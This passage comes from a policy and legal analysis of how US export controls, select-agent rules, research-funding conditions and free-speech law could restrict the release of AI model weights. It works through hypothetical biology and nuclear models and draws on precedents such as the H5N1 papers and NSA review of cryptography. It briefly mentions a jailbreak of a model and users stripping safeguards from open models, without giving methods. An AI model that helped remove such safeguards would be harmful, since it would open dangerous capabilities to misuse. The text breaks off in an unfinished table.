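Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to requiring a licence, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Both proposals, like Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, would leave stronger state laws in place.

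A requirement for approval before release would avoid the puzzle about the accountant in Paris, since the government could block a model without showing that anyone had exported it. But if these proposals define frontier models by size or general ability, as ECCN 4E091 did, they would also not cover a small model trained on dangerous measurements.

### Could BIS send a letter about Model C?

Officials were worried about what Fable 5 could do for a hacker, not about its training data, and they did not allege that its weights contained anything secret or listed. Of the three tests for regulating weights, they applied the capability test, and the public evidence was one jailbreak. But the same procedure could restrict a model trained on sensitive data, and it is very fast. Lutnick's letter took two unlisted models offline in an evening, while ECCN 4E091 was on the control list for 22 months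 without anyone enforcing it.

A letter to the university that trained Model C might have a firmer legal basis than the one to Anthropic. Just Security explains that Commerce can require a licence by letter for activity that it finds may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. If officials feared that a particular foreign laboratory would use Model C in that way, they could name the laboratory, as BIS normally does. Sending the weights to that laboratory would also clearly be an export. The university could comply without shutting anything down, because it knows who the ten people on the project are and what citizenship each holds. Anthropic, by contrast, had to change its privacy policy after the June order before it could collect users' nationality.

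BIS would face the same arguments about access and answers over Model B, which its developer hosts, as it did over Fable 5. It would not need to send a letter about Model A, because the Atomic Energy Act already restricts any nuclear secrets in that model, and the laboratory would be the first to know if there were any.

A letter works only if officials learn about the model in time. They heard about Fable 5 because researchers at a large company with a stake in Anthropic were testing the model's safeguards. Few outsiders are likely to test a university's biology model before publication, so BIS might first hear of Model C when the paper and the weights appear online together.

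## Select-agent rules and the control of biological data

BIS may know nothing about Model C until its weights go online, but the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) probably already knows the laboratory that trained it, because the select-agent rules require laboratories to register before they hold a listed pathogen or toxin. The rules strictly limit who may handle these agents, but they hardly cover what people learn from them.

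### How the programme works

Congress first regulated transfers of dangerous pathogens between laboratories in 1996. After the September 2001 attacks, the USA PATRIOT Act made it a crime for certain people to possess listed agents, according to a U.S. House of Representatives report. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 then required everyone who possesses, uses or transfers a listed agent to register. The government had no full record of who held which agents, so Congress gave existing holders 90 days to identify themselves, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*.

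Under that statute, the Health Secretary decides which agents to list by considering how an agent affects people, how easily it spreads and whether doctors can prevent or treat the illness. As of August 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins* has 36 entries for human health, including Ebola virus and ricin, and eight for agents such as anthrax that also threaten animals. The Agriculture Department, which runs the programme jointly with CDC, keeps further lists for livestock and crops.

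A registration certificate lasts up to three years and covers specific agents and activities at one physical site. Anyone who needs access to the agents must first pass an FBI check of electronic records. The check excludes people with serious criminal convictions, fugitives, users of illegal drugs and people in the country unlawfully, among others. Laboratories with the most dangerous agents, known as Tier 1, must also assess whether their staff are suitable and keep reassessing them.

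The custody rules are just as detailed. A laboratory must record who takes an agent out of storage, when, and why. It needs permission for each transfer to another laboratory, and the recipient must be registered for the same agent and report its arrival within two business days. Inspectors can arrive unannounced and copy any relevant record.

At the end of 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered organisations, about a third of them academic, and 8,902 people with approval to handle agents. That year it granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and refused 18 people. It carried out 196 inspections, authorised 231 transfers and did not suspend or revoke any registration. Laboratories reported nine losses, but eight were record-keeping problems and the laboratory involved recovered the ninth item.

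The 2002 statute sets civil penalties of up to $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation. Under federal criminal law, someone who knowingly holds a select agent without registering can get up to five years in prison, and someone the FBI check would exclude can get up to ten.

### Molecules and files

Besides whole organisms, the regulations cover nucleic acids (DNA and RNA) that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, and some that encode listed toxins. This is as close as the programme comes to regulating information, since a piece of DNA matters mainly for its sequence. But the regulations define both recombinant and synthetic nucleic acids as "molecules", so they apply to a tube of DNA that can produce a listed virus and not to a text file containing the same sequence.

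The inventory rules are even written on the assumption that sequences are public. A laboratory must record the characteristics of each agent it stores, and one suggested way is to give the agent's number in GenBank, a public database of genetic sequences.

Model C's weights are neither an organism nor a molecule, so nobody needs to register to hold them. If the university trained Model C on another laboratory's measurements and never held the pathogens itself, the programme would not apply to the university.

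If the university is registered, its security plan must limit each user's access to "select agent and toxin related information, files, equipment" and applications to what that person's role requires. Read literally, this could cover both the measurements and the weights while they are on the laboratory's servers. But the plan is meant to protect the agents from theft, loss and release, which suggests that the drafters were thinking of inventories and door codes. Even read literally, the requirement only limits who can open files on the laboratory's systems. It does not stop the university from publishing, and registered laboratories regularly publish papers about select agents.

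Another provision bars laboratories from conducting three especially risky kinds of experiment, or possessing "products resulting from" them, without approval. A prosecutor would have only a weak argument that a dataset is such a product, because all three kinds of experiment produce altered organisms or DNA, and those are the obvious products.

Courts have read the criminal provisions narrowly too. In 2018 a federal judge in Georgia dismissed a charge of possessing ricin because the statute referred to the wrong sections of the regulations. Congress corrected the reference in 2019. A court that reads the statute this strictly is unlikely to extend it to model weights.

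### What officials could change without Congress

The Health Secretary could list a pathogen designed with AI as a select agent, because the definition of a biological agent includes bioengineered organisms. The Secretary could also require approval for experiments that build organisms from a model's designs.

It is less certain whether the Secretary could require registered laboratories to protect weights trained on their select-agent data. The statute allows security requirements "commensurate with the risk such agent or toxin poses", and that risk includes terrorism. A laboratory might argue that stealing the weights does not make its stored agents any less secure. An order to store the weights securely would be easier to defend than a ban on publishing them, and neither would bind anyone who isn't registered.

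The select-agent statute allows the Secretary to list only biological agents and toxins, which the criminal code defines as living or infectious things, their components and poisonous substances. A regulation therefore could not add model weights to the list. Congress would have to pass a new law before the government could require someone who holds only a file to register.

### Which controls would work on weights

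Congress could borrow the programme's methods for such a law without classifying weights as pathogens. The background check would transfer best. Of the ten people on the Model C team, the Brazilian and Chinese students would need export licences to see listed technology. The select-agent rules exclude foreigners on grounds of nationality only if they are citizens of a state sponsor of terrorism and not permanent residents. Neither Brazil nor China is designated as one, so both students could pass unless their own records disqualified them. The check is also much lighter than a security clearance, which the programme requires only for unescorted access to smallpox virus. But a records check can't identify someone with a clean past who plans to steal the file.

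Select-agent registration works because there are few holders and they stay in one place. A developer that keeps its weights private could register its data centres in much the same way. Registration would not work for an open-weight model, which might have thousands of unknown holders within a day.

Custody logs are less useful for weights than for vials, because a stolen vial is missing from the freezer, while a copied file is still in its original place. A developer can log every time someone opens or moves the weights on its own machines, and those logs might reveal a theft, but not what the thief did next. Inspectors could check a company's logs and access settings, but they could never be sure that no copy existed elsewhere.

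The rules on weakened pathogens may be a better precedent for open weights. The Secretary can exempt a strain that no longer poses a severe threat, but the exemption ends for any sample that someone manipulates to restore its virulence. Congress could likewise exempt a model if its developer had removed dangerous data before training, and require anyone who trained the dangerous capabilities back in to register. This requirement would be hard to enforce, since retraining some biological models is cheap and can be done in private. Officials would also need an agreed test for whether a model was harmless enough to exempt. Laboratories can test whether an inactivated pathogen sample still contains anything viable, but no equivalent test exists for weights.

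### The H5N1 papers

The closest precedent for controlling biological findings as information is a dispute over two papers on bird flu. At a 2011 conference in Malta, the virologist Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam announced that his group had produced an H5N1 virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets have respiratory systems similar to ours, so the virus might also have spread between people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin had a similar result. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

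In December 2011 the United States government's National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. The government passed this on as a request. It could not simply order the journals to comply, because the research was unclassified and the board had only an advisory role. Both journals held the papers back while officials looked for a way to give the full versions to scientists and health authorities who needed them. In January 2012 leading flu researchers voluntarily paused this kind of experiment, and the pause lasted about a year.

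Officials never found a workable way to share the details with some people and not others. In February a meeting of experts at the World Health Organization favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The advisory board examined revised versions in March and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

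Fouchier also faced export controls from his own government. Dutch officials saw an export licence as the only instrument they had, according to a presentation published by UNODA (2021), the UN's disarmament office. On 7 March 2012, the health minister, Edith Schippers, told parliament that sending detailed information about the virus outside the European Union required a permit, CIDRAP News reported in *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012). It was the first time a European government had required an export permit before a scientist could submit a manuscript to an international journal.

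Fouchier at first refused to apply for an export licence, according to CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He could have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000 for publishing without one, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He then applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in April.

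Erasmus went to court to establish that it had never needed an export licence. It lost in September 2013, and CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported that similar Dutch studies would now need permits too. An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling in the summer of 2015, holding that the lower court should not have taken the case because Erasmus had already applied for and received the licence. The *Progressive* case had also ended with the article published and the legal question unresolved.

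The Dutch licence requirement was stronger than the American request because Fouchier risked prison if he ignored it. But it would have had little effect on a paper whose authors, reviewers and publisher were all in the same country, and it came only after Fouchier had described the results in public.

The American plan would be even harder to apply to weights. An editor can cut the methods from a paper and leave something that other scientists can use, but nobody knows how to remove the equivalent information from a trained model. However, a university today could keep Model C on its own servers and let vetted researchers query it, an option the journals lacked in 2012. This would give the researchers much of the benefit without handing over the file.

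### Conditions on federal funding

The United States government has mostly controlled risky biology by attaching conditions to research grants. Policies from 2012 and 2014 covered "dual-use research of concern", meaning legitimate work whose results someone could misuse, and a 2017 policy covered work on potential pandemic pathogens. A broader policy was due to replace them on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which ordered an end to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the new policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

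The office missed that deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as a contractor for NIH, told Reason (2025) there was no practical reason for the delay. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, and officials released it eight days later.

The policy bans federal funding for research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, if the research could have serious consequences for society. An independent body must review projects that might fall into this category before an agency funds them. The policy also bans funding for life sciences research in countries of concern, and for research by institutions or individuals of concern in other foreign countries. Institutions that break the rules can lose their current funding and up to five years of future life sciences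 funding.

The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even if it designs new biological agents, unless it involves one of these foreign entities. The policy applies once researchers propose to use such work to make or modify a dangerous agent. It also requires the White House science office to convene a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy does not outright ban the use of AI in hazardous projects.

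Training Model C is purely computational, so the university could use a federal grant for it. The Chinese student's work on campus would not change this, because the policy concerns research conducted abroad. But if the university moved part of the project to a laboratory in a country of concern, that part could not receive federal money.

The policy might still affect the release of Model C's weights, because it directs institutions to "avoid public release of information compromising national security". If the measurements came from experiments that needed independent review, the university would also have to follow a risk plan, which can limit technology transfer and information sharing. A funding agency could probably use such a plan to keep the weights private. This may be the government's most practical way to restrict Model C now, and it would take effect before publication.

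The policy's power over a university depends entirely on the university wanting federal funding. An institution with federal life sciences funding must report risky experiments that it pays for from other sources, but a company without federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would take a new statute.

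The details were still unsettled in late 2026. One passage of the policy gives funding agencies until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions, while another gives departments until 16 January 2027 to issue theirs. The suspension of potentially dangerous gain-of-function research under the 2025 order continues until an agency's guidance and the review process are in place.

### Controlling data before training

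Some researchers want to control the most dangerous data before anyone can train a model on them. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose sorting new biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), according to what a model could learn from them. Several of the same researchers argued for such controls in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*.

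| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main access rule |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Managed access with logs |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Users prove who they are |
| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect people spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Officials approve each use |
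| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the known natural forms | Users pass screening in advance |

Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. Bloomfield and colleagues say only that the researchers, who had met for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, supported data controls in general.

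Bloomfield and colleagues expect the "vast majority" of biological data to stay at BDL-0, but they give no percentage. BDL-1 alone could include the genetic sequence of any virus that infects a eukaryote, but the rules would apply only to new data, so everything already in public databases would remain there. The share affected would therefore depend on what laboratories measure in future.

Congress would set up an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, security, law and ethics, to write the detailed rules. Scientists would classify their own data before collecting them, and an institutional or regional committee would check the classification by a fixed deadline. The Board would review the most worrying projects itself, and researchers could appeal to an independent body. Unlike the funding policies, these rules would bind private companies. If Congress did not act,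 NIH could start with the scientists it funds.

For the upper two levels, researchers would send their code to the data in secure computing environments, and only results that had passed a check could leave. Bloomfield and colleagues want these environments to block the export of raw weights from models trained on high-hazard data. They also mention safety tests that a model would have to pass before it could leave, so they do not seem to want every such model kept there permanently.

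The measurements behind Model C could easily fall into BDL-3 or BDL-4, depending on the pathogens and what the laboratory measured. The university could then train the model but probably not post its weights. The framework would not affect Model B, which was trained on text that was already public.

The proposal has an advantage over controlling weights because biological data are expensive to produce and come from relatively few laboratories, whereas computers and training code are widely available. Bloomfield and colleagues also argue that controlling data could make open-weight models safer to release, since people who download them would find it harder to get the data needed to add dangerous abilities.

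Controlling biological data works only if models need the data they are denied. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that measurements of how viruses behave matter more than genetic sequences alone, but they acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences. If these predictions keep improving, the levels would need revising, and controls on new measurements would achieve less because so many sequences are already public.

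The levels are also hard to apply as written. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise earlier research policies for requiring scientists to judge what results were "reasonably anticipated", yet their own definitions depend on what data are "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model. They want the Board to replace these descriptions with precise lists of virus families, data types and quantities. Such lists would be easier to follow but, like the select-agent list, could omit dangers that nobody has thought to name.

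Biologists who favour open data worry most about delay. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, generally favours the proposal but points out that it might have restricted much of the early research on the virus. Studies of how mutations affected the virus's ability to enter cells and evade antibodies produced the kind of data the upper levels cover, and vaccine developers needed that data quickly.

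Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. That answers much of the objection, but someone would have to decide quickly whether an outbreak was significant, in the first weeks, when scientists know least. Earlier data on related viruses might also still be restricted when researchers needed them. NIH's experience with human genetic data suggests that access could be slow, since its committees can take months to decide on requests. Bloomfield and colleagues cite these delays as the reason for guaranteed deadlines and appeals.

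A related proposal would control the models instead of the data. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends different levels of access depending on a tool's risks and on who wants to use it. The university could adopt this for Model C without waiting for a new law, but it would have to pay for servers and for staff to vet users, probably for years after the grant ends. Posting the weights costs almost nothing, and academic committees are more likely to give researchers credit for that than for managing access.

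## Published research and the release of open weights

Export law may let the university post Model C's weights without seeking permission. The EAR exclude most information once it is published, as well as research results that scientists intend to publish. The Atomic Energy Act has neither exclusion, so uploading weights that fall outside the EAR could still violate the Act.

### What counts as published

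Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is published when the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Release through a library, an open conference, a subscription that anyone may buy or a public website qualifies. So does sending a manuscript, dataset, algorithm or "other representation of knowledge" to co-authors, journal reviewers or conference organisers, if the sender intends it to be made public once accepted. Under this rule, the university could probably send Model C's weights to a reviewer in Brazil.

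An open-weight licence can affect whether the weights meet the condition about dissemination. Weights released under a licence that forbids military use, as Meta's did, are probably still published, because the licence limits what people may do with the file but not whom they may give it to. If a developer makes every user promise not to pass the file on, the weights are probably not published, even if thousands of people have them.

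### Research that scientists intend to publish

The fundamental-research exclusion applies earlier, while the work is under way. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines such research as science, engineering or mathematics whose results people ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The results are outside the EAR if the researchers intend to publish them and are free to do so. A journal does not have to accept the paper, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*.

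A sponsor may briefly delay a paper to protect a patent, or check that it doesn't reveal the sponsor's own secrets. If the sponsor can block publication for other reasons, the project loses the exclusion until that restriction ends.

If Model C qualifies, the Brazilian and Chinese students need no licence to work with the project's results. However, the exclusion doesn't cover controlled technology that someone supplies for the research. If the laboratory developed the production method itself and means to publish it, all ten people may read it, but if a company supplied the method in confidence, the two students still need licences to see it. Weights that reproduce the company's method would be both a result of the research and a copy of technology supplied for it, and the regulation doesn't address that case.

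Conditions on federal money can also end the exclusion. BIS gives the example of a government right to review papers and withhold permission to publish, but a general reminder about export law doesn't have this effect. The 2026 life sciences policy tells institutions to avoid releases that compromise national security, which is probably too general to end the exclusion. A risk plan that let an agency veto the release of Model C's weights would be specific enough, and the students might then need licences for work they had been doing without them.

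### Does an upload need a licence?

Model B's weights, by contrast, are a commercial secret until the company that owns them decides to release them. Until then they are subject to the EAR, and uploading them to a public website sends them abroad. If the upload is an export of unpublished technology, the company must first get any required licence, but if it is publication, the company needs none, because the weights stop being subject to the EAR as they become public.

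An older version of the rules, reproduced in COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations* (2001), excluded technology and software that "are already published or will be published". The current rule excludes what "has been made available", which could mean that the exclusion begins only after publication. But when the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed the revision in 2015, it said that it would keep its long-standing position on published information. The current text also lists posting on the internet as a way to publish, with no approval step. The better reading is that a developer can end export control by publishing the weights itself. The 2025 rule on weights did not control published models either.

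Most weights need no licence for most destinations, so whether publishing them itself requires a licence would matter mainly if BIS sent an "is informed" letter imposing a licence requirement on a developer that was about to release a model. The weights would still be subject to the EAR when the letter arrived. The government could argue that the upload broke the licence requirement, and the developer could reply that the upload took the weights outside the regulations. The EAR's text does not settle this, and any court would also have to consider free speech.

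Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce these risks, but only at the right chokepoints. For a developer's own weights, the last chokepoint is just before the developer uploads them.

### Files that make guns

BIS has already made an exception for one kind of published file. Since 2020, section 734.7(c) has kept certain files for producing firearms under the EAR even after someone posts them online. It applies only to files for a listed firearm, frame or receiver that are "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer, a computer-controlled machine tool or similar equipment.

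Design files for 3D-printed firearms had been under the State Department's stricter arms rules, and an injunction kept them there after the department tried to transfer them to Commerce. The transfer took full effect on 26 May 2021, when the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit issued its mandate (Federal Register, 2021). According to 3D Printing Industry's *U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security imposes EAR restrictions*, BIS guidance then required a licence to post any file that "once converted" would be executable code for producing a firearm. That covers some design files that a printer cannot read yet, so BIS has interpreted "ready for insertion" broadly.

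The exception is the best precedent for controlling published weights because it depends on what a file does in a machine. Weights also work in a machine, and a user can run them without understanding the numbers. BIS could add a similar paragraph for a defined class of weights.

The comparison is weaker in other ways. A gun file has one use, which officials can identify by looking at the file or printing it, whereas Model C has many uses, most of them harmless, and anyone misusing it would still have to turn its predictions into laboratory work. The exception also covers only posting on the internet, so it doesn't apply to someone who hands out copies on a drive. The same section makes one other exception, for published encryption software, but that software escapes control if the developer meets certain conditions about the source code.

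### Classify it or leave it free

The policy behind the research exclusion grew out of a Cold War dispute about Soviet use of American science. In 1982, a National Academies panel chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, published *Scientific Communication and National Security*. The panel found that a good deal of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but very little of it through universities and open publication.

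The panel wanted no restrictions on university research unless the technology met all four of its criteria. It wrote the criteria with the Soviet Union in mind, but they apply reasonably well to model weights.

| Corson criterion | General open-weight model | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| The field moves fast, with a short time from science to application | Yes | Yes |
| It has direct military uses, or is dual-use and concerns production | Partly | Only if it helps people produce a pathogen |
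| A rival would gain a significant military benefit soon | Doubtful if the rival has similar models | Depends on the measurements |
| The United States is the only source, or other sources guard it equally well | No, because Chinese developers publish strong models | Possibly, because the measurements are unpublished |

For a few projects that met all four criteria but did not warrant classification, the panel allowed limited written agreements. Under these, the government could exclude citizens of named countries from the project or take 60 days to request changes to a paper, but it could not require the changes. The panel did not want officials to use export rules for government-funded university research in this grey area.

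Three years later, President Reagan's directive NSDD-189 dropped the grey area. The directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), says that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control, agencies should use classification, and they should consider it before they award a grant. AIP's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, an editorial from the time, called the directive a milestone. UIDP's *Contract Accord 7* dates the directive's most recent reaffirmation to 2010.

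The directive covers only federally funded research at colleges, universities and laboratories, and it allows other restrictions "as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned soon afterwards that the directive contained a loophole. The exception for statutes is wide, because export control also rests on statutes.

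A rule that research is either classified or unrestricted is clear, and it spares scientists from guessing what officials might object to. It works less well for Model C, because officials can classify the weights only if the government owns, commissioned or controls them, and an ordinary research grant may not meet that condition. The weights could therefore be dangerous but impossible to classify. Corson's panel had kept its grey area for roughly this kind of case.

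### The NSA and academic cryptography

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, tried several ways to control academic research on encryption. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) dates the first attempt to 1975, when the agency tried to stop the National Science Foundation (NSF) from funding such research.

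In July 1977 an NSA employee, writing from his home address, warned a professional society that a coming symposium might break the arms export rules. Martin Hellman of Stanford was due to present work there with two students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) reports that a university lawyer told Hellman that Stanford would defend him but could not go to jail for him. Hellman presented the students' papers while they stood beside him on stage, and nobody was prosecuted. The following year the Justice Department concluded in a non-binding memorandum that using the arms rules to stop scientists from disclosing their own cryptographic ideas was unconstitutional.

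The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then sought a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act. According to an internal NSA history, the bill was "dead on arrival" because neither Congress nor the Carter administration wanted more military control over trade and universities. Inman turned to voluntary review. At the agency's request, the American Council on Education set up a study group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's top lawyer.

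*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes a system that a study group recommended for NSA review of research papers. Authors would send a paper to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. The agency would promptly return it with any proposed cuts or delays, and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Neither authors nor publishers had to take part or accept the result. George Davida, a member of the group, dissented, fearing that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review. The government had earlier put a secrecy order on Davida's encryption device and then lifted it.

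By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and objected to two, and the parties settled both cases. Pierce quotes a description of the scheme as "all but officially ignored", which seems too strong because the whole field produced fewer than 100 papers a year.

Accounts differ on when the reviews stopped. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the process "fell apart" after a decade as uses for cryptography multiplied. But the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) says that it was still in effect and had caused no apparent lasting harm to research. Perhaps the procedure formally remained in place after most authors had stopped using it.

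Inman later said the damage was less than the NSA had feared, because the researchers' ideas caught on more slowly than expected and there was "no demand" for encryption systems outside governments. He also said that in hindsight he would have wanted strong encryption to reach businesses quickly. This is one man's memory, but it deserves some weight because it goes against his former agency's position. Hellman had regrets too, and said ego had driven some of his decisions in the dispute.

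Wallerstein doubted that other fields could copy the system. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, and the NSA understood their work because it used cryptography every day. Even so, its reviewers approved a grant to Ronald Rivest without realising that the work would lead to RSA, one of the most important encryption systems published. General AI models would be far harder to review. Özcan and colleagues count more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face alone. Biology models trained on dangerous measurements would suit such review better, since few organisations are registered to hold select agents. But a review that ran alongside publication would be too late for weights, so a university would have to wait for an answer before uploading them.

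### Nuclear facts stay restricted

Inman had good reason to want something like the Atomic Energy Act. Publishing most information releases it from control under the EAR, but publishing nuclear information may be a crime under the Act. No rule automatically releases nuclear information from control because someone has published it or worked it out independently.

Publication therefore would not help anyone holding Model A, and the EAR excludes published technology only if it is unclassified. The owner of Model B could remove its weights from the EAR's scope by posting them, but could still violate the Atomic Energy Act if the weights revealed Restricted Data.

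### What open weights have contributed

Much of the good evidence about what weights contain exists because developers published some models' weights. Cooper and colleagues could calculate the chance that a model would reproduce each passage of a book because they had the weights of all 14 models they tested. Ahmed and colleagues had to extract text from hosted models, under settings that differed between companies. Published weights also let other scientists repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later, which is impossible with a hosted model once the company has withdrawn it.

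Open weights are useful to people who can't or won't depend on someone else's server. The three nuclear weapons laboratories built their shared prototype on Meta's Llama models and trained it at their own sites. Businesses that relied on Fable 5 lost access to it for 18 days in June 2026, but the government could not have switched off a model they had already downloaded.

The Evo 2 team published its biology model's weights, code and training data. Outside scientists can use the model in their own work and check how well leaving certain viruses out of the training data limited what it can do.

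The economic evidence is less direct. Özcan and colleagues cite one study estimating that open science is worth €65–95 billion a year to the European Union's economy, and another projecting that open-source software will add about 2.2 per cent to national GDPs in the long run. Neither study measured open weights, and Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that studies specific to them are scarce.

The same is true of the benefit to poorer countries. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, recorded nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before, and a surge of contributors from Africa, Asia and Latin America. This suggests that open tools spread widely, but it doesn't show how much of the work needed open weights. Users must also pay for computers to run the models, even when the download is free. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight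 Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open models run on a personal device while others need specialised hardware. Kimi K3, at about five terabytes, is too large for most universities in rich countries to run, let alone those in poor ones.

Corson's panel believed that secrecy would itself harm security by slowing research and making it harder to train new scientists. It preferred "security by accomplishment", or staying ahead by doing better work. The panel was experienced, but its view was a judgement rather than a measurement. The history of cryptography gives that view firmer support, since the NSA's worst fears did not come true and the businesses Hellman wanted to protect did need protection.

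### The case for holding some weights back

The strongest reason for caution is that nobody can recall a published model, so a developer has to be right the first time. Hedlin adds that users can often easily remove an open model's safeguards. Özcan and colleagues cite evidence that even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken safeguards when they fine-tune a model. They also warn that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety. That is fair, but it doesn't show that open models are dangerous, and a restriction needs a better basis than general unease about powerful models.

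Withholding the weights of general American models has a limited effect, because most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Hedlin reports an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber skills. Lawfare reports that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to different models, in late 2024 to roughly 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. A few months' delay can still be valuable if defenders use it to repair software, but it is a poor reason for a permanent ban.

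Model C is different because its developer may be the only one with the measurements. Keeping its weights private could delay misuse until another laboratory repeats the experiments, which might take years. A sensible class of restricted weights would therefore be small, limited to models trained on dangerous data that people can't get elsewhere, once testers have found a specific harmful ability that the developer can't remove. Any restriction should end if equivalent data or models become public, since it would then burden only the people who obey it.

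The Trump administration has shown little interest in limiting open weights as such. In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, suggested that the United States opposed export controls on them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). A narrow rule for models like Model C need not conflict with that position, because it would affect very few open models.

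### Sharing a model without publishing it

Under vetted access, a developer keeps the model and lets chosen people use it. One example is Anthropic's Mythos 5, which Techdirt's *export controls* describes as limited to companies vetted beforehand. The university could give vaccine researchers accounts for Model C and refuse strangers. But somebody has to decide who is a legitimate researcher, and a scientist at an unfamiliar institution in a poor country may find it harder to prove their legitimacy than one at Harvard.

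In a staged release, the developer starts with a less capable version or a smaller group of users and watches for problems before releasing more widely. OpenAI published the weights of its early language model GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November 2019, beginning with the smallest. Staging gives outsiders time to find problems before the largest model is public. It would be less useful for Model C if misuse took months of laboratory work and left no trace online, because seeing no misuse in the first stage would then be little evidence of safety.

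A secure research facility can offer closer access by letting approved people examine or run the weights on machines that prevent copies from leaving. Los Alamos has a similar arrangement with Venado, its classified supercomputer. A university consortium could build a less restrictive version for biology. Visiting scientists could then test what Model C had memorised, or compare it with a version trained on filtered data. They can't do either properly through a query interface. They would have to travel or wait for a slot, and the facility would have to check the results they took away.

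Export law makes all of these arrangements harder than publication. Under BIS's rule, research results become subject to the EAR once a university decides to keep them restricted. If the university posts Model C's weights, the Chinese student may download them freely, but if it keeps them in a secure facility for safety reasons, it must first work out whether they contain listed technology and whether the student needs a licence. BIS could extend the research exclusion to models that a university shares under approved safeguards, so that restricting access, which the university can later reverse, would not require more paperwork than publication.

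## Free-speech limits on licensing weights

If BIS added Model C's weights to the short list of published files that stay under export control, the university could argue that the rule violated the First Amendment's protection of speech. No court is known to have decided whether model weights are speech. Courts have disagreed for thirty years about how the First Amendment applies to computer code. In February 2026, a federal appeals court made it harder to claim protection for files that mainly make machines work.

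### How a court would proceed

If Congress banned the publication of weights like Model C's and the university sued, the judge would first ask whether posting the file is speech. If it isn't, the government would need only a reasonable purpose for the ban and would almost certainly win. If it is, the government could still win, because it may restrict some speech when it has good enough reasons.

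How strong the government's reasons for restricting speech must be depends on whether the law is content-based or content-neutral. A content-based law restricts speech because of its subject or message, while a content-neutral law restricts it for some other reason. Mark and Scher compare a state ban on cannabis imagery in public service announcements, which is content-based, with a ban on all televised announcements after 10 pm, which is content-neutral.

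The judge would also ask whether the law works as a prior restraint, as a licence requirement or an injunction may.

| Restriction | Level of scrutiny | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
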